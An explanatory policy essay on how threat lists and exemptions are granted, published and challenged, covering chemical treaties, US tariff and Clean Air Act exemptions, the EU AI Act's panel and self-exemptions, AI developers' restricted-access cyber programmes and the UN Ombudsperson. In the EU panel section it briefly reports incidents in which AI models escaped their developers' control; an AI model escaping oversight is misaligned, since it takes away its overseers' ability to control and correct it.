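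The Conference of the Parties must take due account of the committee's recommendations, but it can depart from them. Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Krishnamurthy in *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* that the committee had not discussed some of the exemptions governments added for the insecticide chlorpyrifos in 2025. Carlini sees this as politics undermining science, and thinks claims that no alternatives exist often hide economic interests.

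Carlini's organisation campaigns against such exemptions, so its reading of the motives calls for some caution. A government might well know about a local pest that never came up in the committee. Chlorpyrifos has many uses, and a late request is not necessarily dishonest.

However, that would be a reason for the conference to send late requests back to the committee rather than decide without it. The conference could grant a late request for two years, until its next meeting, and let the exemption lapse unless the committee had found a real need by then. A government with a real pest problem would lose little, while one acting for a manufacturer would have to defend its claim before people who know the alternatives.

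Better access to data would not have solved this problem, because the committee had studied chlorpyrifos at length and governments could add to its list of exemptions without showing that it had missed anything.

### The European Union's AI panel

The European Union's AI Act includes something close to a threat list. It classes some general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, as posing systemic risk. Developers of these systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

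A scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. The panel can start work on an alert without being asked, so unlike the OPCW's Board, it can propose candidates for the list.

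The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), are less generous:

- An alert needs a majority of all members, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60.
- The AI Office has two weeks to act on a complete alert or close it. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.
- The panel cannot demand company data itself. A member leading one of its tasks can ask the AI Office to obtain the data, with the backing of a third of the members (20 out of 60). The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate.
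- Only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task may see the data, and only for a limited time.

The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses to ask a company for data, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. This seems backwards, because ignoring a warning about a dangerous model could do far more harm than withholding a document.

Publication is also incomplete. The panel's opinions and recommendations go on a public website unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not list alerts among the items to publish. An official who wanted to suppress an alert could close it within two weeks, and outsiders might never learn that it existed.

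Nobody appears to have tested this yet. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel only after ten months of that year had passed, so nobody could have issued an alert for most of it.

The panel has since had some influence by less formal means. After incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' control, it held a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work and mentions no qualified alert. The absence of any mention is weak evidence of timidity, because the panel was under six months old and the incidents were already in the news, so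 the AI Office would have learned little from an alert.

Access to facts looks like the more serious weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. A panel that sees only what companies choose to report could end up in the same position as the OPCW's Board in 2011. The political scientist Nolan McCarty's work suggests that this dependence on companies for information gets worse as an industry becomes more complex.

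### Making advice hard to ignore

The three bodies have different gaps:

| | OPCW Board | Stockholm committee | AI Act panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it start the process of listing? | No, only a state can | No, only a state can | Yes, by an alert |
| Where do its facts come from? | Published science and what states volunteer | Published science, governments and industry | Published science and company data that the AI Office agrees to request |
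| Must the decision-makers explain a departure? | No | No | Not when closing an alert |

The OPCW's Director-General responds to the Scientific Advisory Board's reports but cannot change the list. The states that can change it are not required to respond to the Board.

Publishing the advice is the easiest improvement, because it lets outsiders see when a government has ignored it. The growth in chlorpyrifos exemptions is visible only because the shorter list was public before the negotiations began. Some advice has to stay secret, particularly on nerve agents, but a board can usually publish its conclusion without the chemistry.

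Requiring an agency to explain why it departs from scientific advice is a stronger safeguard, provided that someone can enforce the requirement. When the EPA sets national limits on common air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, it must explain any important departure from its scientific advisers' recommendations. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the advisers had recommended 13 to 14. A federal court sent the limit back to the EPA in 2009 because the agency had not adequately justified it. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012, six years after its original decision.

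Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a United Nations commission of governments decides which drugs to list, but the World Health Organization's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". Governments may still refuse to list a drug for economic or social reasons, but they are not supposed to refuse by disputing how dangerous it is.

Under a similar rule in the Stockholm Convention, a government could still win a chlorpyrifos exemption that the committee thought unnecessary, but it would have to admit that alternatives existed and argue that they cost too much. This seems better than letting scientists decide everything. They have no special authority on how much a country should pay to avoid a risk, and governments that could never overrule them might leave the treaty. But the rule would also give anyone who wants to influence the list more reason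 to influence which scientists are chosen.

Access to data is the hardest condition to meet, because advisers may not know what they are missing. Under European chemicals law, firms that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical a year must generally register data on it before they can sell it. The invented inspectorate could likewise ban the wood preservative until the timber firm handed over its well tests. The same approach could work for AI companies, because they want to sell their models in Europe.

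Making permission to sell a chemical depend on disclosing its data would not have worked for Novichok, because a government with a secret nerve agent is not asking for permission to sell it and loses nothing by withholding the data. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to demand a challenge inspection of another, but the 45 states that formally questioned Russia in October 2021 about Navalny's poisoning did not request one.

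## Do public registers restrain those who grant exemptions?

Critics of the chlorpyrifos exemptions could count the extra ones because the Stockholm Convention's scientists had already published a shorter list. Few exemptions come with a benchmark like that. A public register is meant to let outsiders check every exemption, and how well they can do so depends on what officials write in it. The invented inspectorate could record the furniture factory's exemption in either of these ways:

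| | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A furniture manufacturer | The factory's name, address and owner |
| Scope | Solvents | 400 litres a year of the old paint stripper, for oak veneer only |
| Grounds | Economic necessity | The citrus stripper lifts the veneer |
| Evidence | On file | A laboratory's test report, attached |
| End date | Until further notice | 30 June 2028 |

A neighbour who reads the vague entry learns only that somebody may use some solvent. The useful entry contains a claim that people can test. For example, the maker of the citrus stripper could buy oak veneer and repeat the experiment, and would know when to object to a renewal.

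A register should also include refusals. If it lists only successful applicants, the public can't tell whether the minister's friends are approved more often than other applicants. If one hospital gets an exemption for sterilising gas and another is refused, only the first appears in the register.

### When an unregistered exemption has no force

Most registers only report exemptions that have already taken effect. For example, a minister signs a letter allowing a factory to use a restricted chemical stripper, the factory starts using it, and a clerk publishes the details later or forgets to. The exemption is valid even if it is never published, so anyone who wants to hide it can leave it out of the register.

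The law could instead make registration a condition of the exemption. An inspector who found the stripper at the factory would check the register and seize the drum if the factory was not listed. The factory would have a strong reason to make sure its entry existed and was correct. The Stockholm Convention's register of specific exemptions works roughly like this, since a state obtains an exemption by registering for it.

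Diplomats have tried a strict and a mild version of this rule on secret treaties. The Covenant of the League of Nations provided in 1919 that no new treaty would bind a member until the League had registered it. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether an unregistered treaty was void. Under the milder rule in the United Nations Charter of 1945, an unregistered treaty can still bind the states that signed it, but they cannot rely on it before a UN body. Even the mild version would be powerful for exemptions, because a factory that could not rely on its exemption when prosecuted would have little protection left.

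American law protects people from secret rules more than from secret exemptions. An agency generally cannot enforce an unpublished rule against someone who did not know about it. But an exemption relieves its holder of a burden, so the holder has little reason to complain that it was not published.

There are two practical objections to making registration a condition. A hospital may need a banned gas tonight, in which case the inspectorate could grant a provisional exemption that lapses after three days unless someone registers it. A navy may not want to reveal what its dockyard is stripping, in which case the inspectorate could seal the entry but let a committee of legislators read it. More fundamentally, a minister can register a bad exemption as easily as a good one. The best evidence on whether publicity discourages bad exemptions comes from tariffs.

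### Favouritism in the open

In July 2018 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. By September 2019 these covered nearly all of the roughly $550 billion of goods America imported from China each year, at an average rate of about 20%. Importers could apply to exempt individual products. The USTR alone decided, and exemptions lasted a year but could be renewed. The official criteria favoured products whose tariffs would seriously harm American interests, products that companies could not buy outside China, and products that were not strategically important to China.

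Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether political ties also mattered. Of all 52,747 applications, they kept the 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete data. The USTR had approved 1,022 of these and rejected 5,993.

American companies cannot give money directly to candidates for federal office, but they can sponsor a political action committee, which collects donations from employees and passes them on. For each company, the researchers added up the committee's donations to each party and the company's own lobbying spending. They divided these sums by the company's total assets, so that big companies would not look well connected merely because of their size. They also checked whether the company had hired lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration at some other time.

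All the donations and lobbying dated from the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, so companies are unlikely to have donated in order to win these exemptions. If they had, it would have been harder to tell cause from effect.

Fotak and his co-authors then estimated how each kind of tie changed an application's chances, allowing for the company's size, profitability and industry, the type of product and the official criteria. A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ.

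| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

The average application had a 14.6% chance of approval. Higher donations to Republicans would raise that to about 18.5%, and higher donations to Democrats would lower it to about 11.2%. Companies that had hired lobbyists with ties to the administration also did better.

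The official criteria still mattered. Products on a list of China's strategic priorities were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval. Fotak and colleagues call this figure nearly implausible and attribute it to the USTR almost never approving such products. They estimate that political spending produced about 94 additional approvals, roughly a tenth of the total. This net figure understates the distortion because an approval that a Republican donor gained cancels out one that a Democratic donor lost.

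### Favours or better information?

The effect of lobbying in the study is as consistent with better-informed decisions as with favouritism. A company that talks to officials may explain its problem better, which may help them decide more wisely.

The penalty for donating to Democrats is much harder to explain this way. Employees' support for the other party doesn't reduce what a company knows about its supply of bicycle parts, and it gives officials no obvious reason to find the company's evidence weaker. Fotak and his co-authors therefore infer that politicians were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents. Donations to senators, especially those on committees with influence over the process, had larger effects, which also suggests that politics played a part.

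Companies do not donate at random, so something else about Republican donors might have helped them get exemptions. The researchers tried excluding companies from Republican states, excluding the industries that donate most, and adjusting for the number of jobs at stake. They also looked at cases where several companies had requested exemptions for the same product code and received different answers. The donation results held in every test, but in several the lobbying effect became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

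Some details fit favouritism less well. Companies that had donated to President Trump's inauguration did no better than others. An exemption also covered every company importing the same product, which made it a poor way to reward a donor, since rivals benefited too. Favouritism still seems the best explanation for the overall pattern, but the study cannot show which approvals were favours.

This also may not have been capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires intentional action by industry to shift the policy. The donations came before anyone expected these tariffs. The politicians may have been using the exemptions for their own purposes, with companies as beneficiaries or victims. A safeguard aimed only at industry lobbying would not address that. The evidence covers only one administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they were still collecting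 data on the relatively few exemptions handled under President Biden.

### What publicity achieved

The tariff process was fairly public. Applications and decision letters were online, and they provided the study's data on company names, products, claims about substitutes and outcomes. It was much less clear how the USTR weighed its criteria, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board called the process a black box.

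This publicity did not stop the favouritism, which investors seem to have known about. When the USTR approved an application, the company's shares rose by about half a percent more than expected over five days, a gain of some $51 million for the median company. The rise was about 2% for companies whose donations made approval unlikely, but there was no significant rise for those whose donations made it likely, presumably because investors already expected approval.

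Publicity did make it possible to detect the favouritism, but detection took a lot of work and came late. A few approvals looked odd on their own. For example, Meco, a Tennessee grill maker that had spent $40,000 on lobbying, won several exemptions although its parts fell under China's strategic programme. But researchers found the wider pattern only by matching thousands of decisions to a separate public record of political donations, and they needed the refusals as well as the approvals to find it. By the time a journal accepted the work, the original one-year exemptions had long expired. Nobody knows whether a secret process would have been worse, because there was none to compare.

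For comparison, Fotak and colleagues examined the Commerce Department's separate exemption process for steel and aluminium tariffs, which had better oversight. Requests and comments were public, and an inspector general monitored the process. In a sample of 14,671 requests, political donations and lobbying made no difference to the decisions, which followed the official criteria.

It is hard to know how much credit the inspector general deserves, because Commerce approved nearly 89% of the requests in the sample, which left officials few favours to hand out. A different agency was also applying different criteria. The inspector general warned in 2019 that officials had held unrecorded discussions with interested companies, which created an appearance of improper influence. A register could not have revealed those discussions, but an inspector with access to staff and emails could.

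### The Clean Air Act exemptions

The president's exemptions from American air pollution rules came with much less information. The law allows them only when the technology to comply is unavailable and an exemption is in the interest of national security. No president had used this power before 2025.

Sarah Buckley and other lawyers at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, are suing over the exemptions. One of the group's attorneys gives this tally in Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026):

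| Date | Who received an exemption |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 68 coal plants (71 after a July addition), about a third of the industry |
| July 2025 | 50 chemical plants, nearly 45% of commercial sterilisers and every taconite iron ore processor |
| October 2025 | One of the two operating copper smelters |
| November 2025 | Every coke oven plant |
| July 2026 | 20 more chemical plants |

The last group of plants received its exemptions days before it was due to start complying with some of the rules, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump administration hands out unlawful air pollution exemptions to more petrochemical facilities*.

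The White House's proclamations serve as a register of sorts, but a poor one. The president announced the first exemptions on 8 April 2025 without disclosing how many plants had received them. The EPA posted the list on its website six days later, after EDF had filed a request for it. Olalde found that later proclamations misspelled company names and placed a Louisiana plant in Alabama, and one exempted factory may not exist.

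If registration had been a condition of exemption, the Louisiana plant's owner would have had a good reason to correct the mistake. Instead, outsiders had to work out which plants the president meant.

The grounds were no more informative. According to the NRDC lawyer, each proclamation is little more than a page long and repeats almost the same sentences about technology and national security, without identifying the missing technology. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke plants would not face significant immediate difficulty in complying, but six weeks later the president determined that the necessary technology was unavailable. Some coal plants and sterilisers received exemptions although their own emissions data showed that they could already comply.

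The lawyer represents one party, and the administration gives a different account. A White House spokesperson told Olalde that the old rules required technologies that "don't exist outside the imagination of Biden's EPA bureaucrats", and that critical industries could not operate under the rules. But several utilities had publicly said they were already installing the controls.

Most of the evidence was in the companies' emails, which the public could not see. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, asked the EPA for the names of everyone who had applied. The group sued in June 2025 after receiving none, according to Bloomberg Law (2025). The agency had told the group it would wait for the White House to decide on the requests, although the group had asked only for the requests themselves.

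One of the emails that Olalde eventually obtained came from a Pennsylvania plant that burns waste coal and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. The company argued that keeping its costs down mattered to U.S. security, and the president approved the exemption 11 days later. The EPA had said that it merely forwarded requests, but its internal emails contradicted this. E&E News' *EPA rushed to erect pollution pass program* reports that agency staff had solicited applicants.

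The public still has little information about refusals. Olalde reported in May 2026 that few requests appeared to have failed, and that the administration had not disclosed its decisions for makers of tyres, iron and steel, and lime. A study like the one on tariffs would therefore be very difficult. Researchers could compare the political donations of exempted plants with those of other plants in the same industry, but they could not tell which of the others had been refused an exemption.

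### Where the lawsuits stand

Community and environmental groups have brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington. The court has combined four of them, and by August 2026 it had not ruled on whether the exemptions were lawful. It paused the coal case in September 2025, and NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al* records an agreed request for another pause in March 2026. By then the administration had repealed the stricter mercury rule, which in effect made the coal plants' temporary exemptions permanent.

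The chemical plants' case is further along. The groups asked for judgment in March 2026, and the government replied in May. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that courts have no power to review the president's findings on technology and national security. One reason it gives is that the Clean Air Act requires the president to report every exemption to Congress, which it says suggests that Congress meant to oversee them itself.

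If the court accepts that argument, a duty to report exemptions will have helped remove another check on them. Anyone drafting such a duty should state that it does not replace court review. The lawyers also argue that an exemption "restricts the rights of no one". An exemption does not restrict the formal rights of the plants' neighbours, but it can affect the air they breathe.

Two Democratic senators proposed in April 2026 requiring Congress's consent for each exemption the president grants. That would restrain the president more than a better register could, because someone other than the president would have to agree before an exemption took effect.

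### Exemptions that AI companies grant themselves

The European Union's AI Act lets some companies exempt themselves. The Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the company that develops a system, conclude that its product is not high-risk even if its use is listed. For instance, a provider might conclude this about a program that only sorts CVs into a searchable database for a human recruiter.

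No official has to approve a provider's claim to an exemption. But Article 49(2) of the original Act required the provider to register the system in an EU database, so that outsiders could see who had claimed one.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delete that duty as part of a package to simplify the Act. It argued that a system that poses no significant risk should not require the same paperwork as one that does. The provider would still have to write down its assessment and show it to the authorities if they asked.

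The digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) presents the opposing case, which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals put to EU lawmakers in a joint letter. They warned that deleting the registration requirement would turn the law into a form of self-regulation and make risky systems harder for regulators to find. They added that, by the Commission's estimate, skipping registration would save a company about €100.

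The opponents had the stronger argument. A power to ask for an assessment is of little use to an authority that doesn't know the system exists. The small saving also suggests that filling in the form wasn't the main burden. A company may worry far more that a journalist or competitor will see the entry and question whether its hiring software is harmless. Allowing that scrutiny is a large part of a register's purpose.

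Lawmakers kept the duty to register these systems but shortened the form. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The amended form, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, still requires a provider to enter its name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and market status, and the condition for exemption it relies on.

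The provider no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system, as the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) explains. The provider must keep the full assessment and produce it on request.

Losing the summaries may matter less than it seems, because company lawyers would probably have written many of them in the same few stock phrases, as the White House did in its proclamations. But without a summary, a reader who sees only "narrow procedural task" has little to argue with. Deleting the list of countries is harder to defend, because a national regulator can no longer use the entry to tell whether a system is on sale in its market.

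Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49* shows that entries on police, migration and border systems go into a non-public part of the database. CMS counts registration among the duties that will not apply to the listed uses until December 2027. By its reading, a high-risk system lawfully on the market before then can stay there unregistered as long as its design does not change. The database may therefore miss many systems already in use.

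The exemption also does not depend on registration. A provider that fails to register breaks the law, but its system does not become high-risk. Lawmakers could have limited Article 6(3) to registered systems. A company that forgot or chose not to register would then face all the high-risk duties, and regulators would not have to find it first.

### Who gets past a developer's safeguards?

AI developers also keep their own threat lists. Their usage policies and technical safeguards restrict help with tasks such as breaking into computers, but developers grant exemptions to selected users. The EU database does not cover these exemptions, so outsiders depend on what each developer chooses to publish.

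In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic named about a dozen launch partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not name the more than forty other organisations that it said had access.

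Several of the named partners had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. This overlap has a good innocent explanation, since much of the world runs on software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and any sensible list would include them. A rival software company that had to wait for access might still want to know how Anthropic chose. To judge that, outsiders would need the full list of holders, the reasons for each choice and the applicants Anthropic rejected.

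OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, works on a larger scale. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. In April OpenAI said it was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It published the general conditions but not the participants' names.

Publishing the names of individuals with exemptions would be a mistake, because criminals would know whose accounts to steal. That reason is weaker for large companies and doesn't apply to totals, so a developer could safely publish how many people applied, how many it refused, and how often it withdrew access after misuse.

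Governments are the hardest case. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had adjusted its usage rules for selected government agencies to allow, for example, foreign intelligence analysis. It described the kinds of use it permitted but did not list the agencies. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

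The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. In early rulings, a judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one.

A register would not have protected Anthropic from that pressure. The public learned what the company's limits were mainly because the two sides fell out. If Anthropic had quietly given way, outsiders might never have known.

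OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in the same week and published excerpts from it. Critics argued that the wording left room for domestic surveillance, and within days OpenAI announced an amendment that explicitly ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans. Publicity changed the terms in this case, partly because critics could read some of the actual wording, though they could not check the excerpts against the rest of the contract.

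## What does a right to challenge listings and exemptions achieve?

Critics got OpenAI to amend its Pentagon contract by complaining in public, but the company did not have to answer them. A right to challenge would have required it to respond with reasons. One of the best-documented examples of such a right applies to the Security Council's Al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State (ISIL). People on the list can ask an Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer, to recommend their removal.

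### How Yassin Kadi got a hearing

In October 2001 the Security Council's committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi denied financing terrorism, but nobody showed him the evidence and the UN had no tribunal to hear his case. From 2006 he could write to a "focal point" in the UN secretariat, which passed requests on to the governments that had listed people. Reinl's *UN appoints arbiter for blameless caught on anti-terror watch list* describes growing criticism of the list's fairness in those years.

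Kadi sued in Europe, and in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on his assets because the EU had denied him a hearing and effective review by a court. The court gave the EU three months to fix the problem. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons, invited his comments and froze his assets again. The EU's courts annulled that decision too, and the final judgment, in July 2013, held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. The EU had produced no evidence for the allegations against Kadi.

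This threatened the whole list, since the Security Council depends on national authorities to freeze accounts and stop travellers. In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, and in 2011 it gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations real force. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after he petitioned the office. Other lawsuits and several friendly governments had added to the pressure for reform, but the Council could not easily ignore the prospect of European courts refusing to enforce the list.

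### From petition to decision

The procedure has five steps:

1. A listed person writes to the Ombudsperson explaining why the listing is no longer justified. A lawyer is optional. It can help to show a break with the group, for instance by completing a disassociation programme, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*.
2. The Ombudsperson spends four months, or up to six, gathering information from the state that proposed the listing, the petitioner's own country and others.
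3. A dialogue of two to four months follows. The Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, usually in person, and hears the reply.
4. The Ombudsperson sends the committee a full report with a recommendation and then presents it.
5. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them or a member refers the case to the Security Council. After a referral, the sanctions continue until the Council decides.

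The last step reverses the committee's usual rule, under which a single objection keeps a name on the list. At this step, fourteen members cannot keep a name on the list if the fifteenth disagrees, although any of them can still refer the case to the Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman who had been jailed in France for armed robberies, went through all five steps. His petition reached the committee in December 2023, the Ombudsperson presented the report a year later, and the committee removed him from the list in February 2025, exactly 60 days after the presentation. The committee refused three petitions between July 2024 and March 2025, each on the same day it heard the Ombudsperson.

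The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) explains that the Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to justify a listing now. The Ombudsperson does not review what the committee knew at the time, so removal does not mean that the original listing was wrong. States that want to keep a name on the list must answer the petitioner's arguments with information of their own. A government that stays silent weakens its own case, whereas silence about Novichok kept the nerve agents off the chemical weapons list.

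### Who wins

By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions that went through the whole process, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur soumis en application de la résolution 2734* (2025). It had granted 72 and denied 33. It removed another name in June 2025. According to the office's website in May 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

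Petitions succeeded 69% of the time, whereas the committee's own first review removed 9% of names. People with strong cases are more likely to petition, so the two rates do not show how many listings were unjustified.

Petitioners have also become less successful. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2016) counted 12 refusals in its first 62 completed cases, and the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2021) counted 23 in 88. Splitting the record at those dates gives:

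| Period | Decided | Granted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 81% |
| August 2016 to December 2021 | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| December 2021 to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 41% |

The decline is weak evidence that the office has become less willing to recommend removal. The last period had only 17 cases, and the people with the best cases may have petitioned first. The committee had already refused some of the later petitioners, and the Ombudsperson has changed several times.

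### Secrets, budgets and other lists

Outsiders cannot check whether the refusals were sound, because the reports are confidential and the UN never publishes the names of unsuccessful petitioners. Since 2024, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the report instead of a summary. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, suggested publishing redacted reports on people whom the committee had removed from the list, but worried that governments would then share less information.

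The office has 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified information, plus one made for a particular case, but governments do not always cooperate. In the two cases that ended between April and September 2024, seven states did not reply to Malanjum.

The Ombudsperson also covers only one list. The Council moved the Taliban to a separate list in 2011, and people on that list lost access to the Ombudsperson. They and people on the UN's other sanctions lists still have to use the focal point. The Council strengthened the focal point in 2024 but did not let it make recommendations that take effect by default.

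Malanjum worked as a consultant on contracts that depended on the UN's budget, and in 2024 he reported that the Ombudsperson's office had not achieved full autonomy. He also wrote that governments should not "attempt to influence or coax" the Ombudsperson, which suggests that some had tried. In one case the UN could not pay for his trip to interview a petitioner, and he missed the deadline for his report. The committee gave him two more months.

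The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) reappointed Malanjum until February 2027, but in March 2025 he gave notice that he would leave that October. The office's report gives no reason. His predecessor, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, had also resigned, after complaining that the office lacked institutional independence. The post was empty for almost a year between 2017 and 2018.

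This evidence shows that governments could weaken the office without overruling it, by underfunding it or delaying appointments, though it does not show that any government has dictated a recommendation. A person with powerful backers can also bypass the procedure. In November 2025 the Security Council itself removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister from the list, according to *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2025) from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board.

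### Who complains about an omission?

A listed person knows that the listing harms them and has a strong reason to complain. The victims of a wrongful omission may not know that they are victims, and even if they do, each may have too little at stake to act.

Suppose that listing the wood preservative would cost the timber firm $2 million a year, while the poisoned wells cost 10,000 villagers $500 each. Together the villagers lose $5 million, far more than the firm would. But if a formal challenge costs $20,000, the firm has good reason to contest a listing, while a villager who contested the omission alone would spend far more than the $500 at stake. Giving both the same right to challenge will therefore mostly serve the firm, unless the villagers can organise.

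The Ombudsperson's procedure is unequal even on paper, because listed people can ask to be removed but people endangered by an omission can't ask for a name to be added.

American law on endangered species lets outsiders contest omissions from the list. Anyone can petition the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species. The agency should decide within 90 days whether the petition has substance, and within a year of receiving it whether protection is warranted. Petitioners can sue if the agency misses these deadlines.

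Critics complained that environmental groups used petitions to block building projects and distracted the agency from species in greater need. Berry Brosi, an ecologist, and Eric Biber, a law professor, tested this in *Citizen Involvement in the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2012). They used the agency's own threat scores to compare species that citizens had proposed with those the agency had chosen itself, among 913 species listed since 1986.

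Species proposed by citizens were more likely to conflict with development, as the critics had said, but they were also more threatened on average. One would expect this if the agency had been avoiding species whose protection would upset developers, although Brosi and Biber could not observe its motives. Their study covers only successful petitions, so it shows that citizens can find serious omissions when an expert agency filters their proposals, but not that most petitions deserve to succeed.

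Petitions also cost money to answer. In 2011 the agency asked Congress to cap its spending on them because a few groups had petitioned for hundreds of species. A cap would have eased the burden, but it would also have let the agency ignore a good petition once the money ran out.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention appears to contain one of the strongest challenge rights in any treaty. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. OPCW inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the accused state may not refuse the inspection. It may negotiate limits on how much inspectors see, such as covering equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

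Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the default favours the accuser, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of the Council's members (31 of 41), on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

No state appears to have requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Defenders of the procedure say it may deter cheating even if no one uses it. Some deterrence is plausible, but it can't explain why governments that publicly accuse others of cheating don't request inspections. The United States, for example, has for years formally judged Russia to be violating the treaty but has not requested one.

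Accusers have several reasons not to demand an inspection. They might have to reveal how they learned of a site. The accused could move the evidence or retaliate by demanding an inspection too, and an inspection that found nothing would appear to clear the accused. Governments also have milder options, such as asking for clarification.

When only governments can challenge a listing or exemption, they will weigh each challenge against everything else they want from whoever they accuse. An American environmental group that petitions to protect a rare snail has few such conflicts. It does not need to stay on good terms with developers, and its members may admire it for picking the fight.

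### Why two advocates can beat one investigator

Economists have worked out when decision-makers can rely on information from people with something to gain. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assume that these people can hide evidence but can't fake it.

Suppose the timber firm has tested its preservative and scored the harm from 1 (slight) to 4 (severe). It may show the inspectorate the result or say nothing. If the inspectorate assumes that a silent firm has the average score of 2.5, firms with a 1 or 2 will show their results. Silence then means a 3 or 4, so a careful inspectorate raises its guess to 3.5, and a firm with a 3 will now show its result too. In the end only a firm with a 4 stays silent, so the inspectorate can infer its score.

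This works only if the inspectorate knows that the firm has test results, knows what the firm wants and follows the reasoning through. A naive inspectorate that kept guessing 2.5 would underestimate every 3 and 4. But if the villagers had the same results, they would publish the 3s and 4s while the firm published the 1s and 2s, so even a naive inspectorate would learn the truth. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge rest on similar reasoning.

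More generally, Milgrom and Roberts show that competition between informed parties protects a naive decision-maker if, whenever the decision is about to go wrong, at least one of them prefers the right decision and can prove the case for it. Two firms that both want the preservative to stay legal do not meet that condition.

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask who will look for the evidence. Suppose an inspectorate can grant an exemption, refuse it or settle on a compromise. Searching for evidence on one side costs K and succeeds with probability x. The inspectorate compromises if it gets evidence on both sides or on neither. It can't see how hard anyone searches, so it can only pay a reward, w, that depends on the decision.

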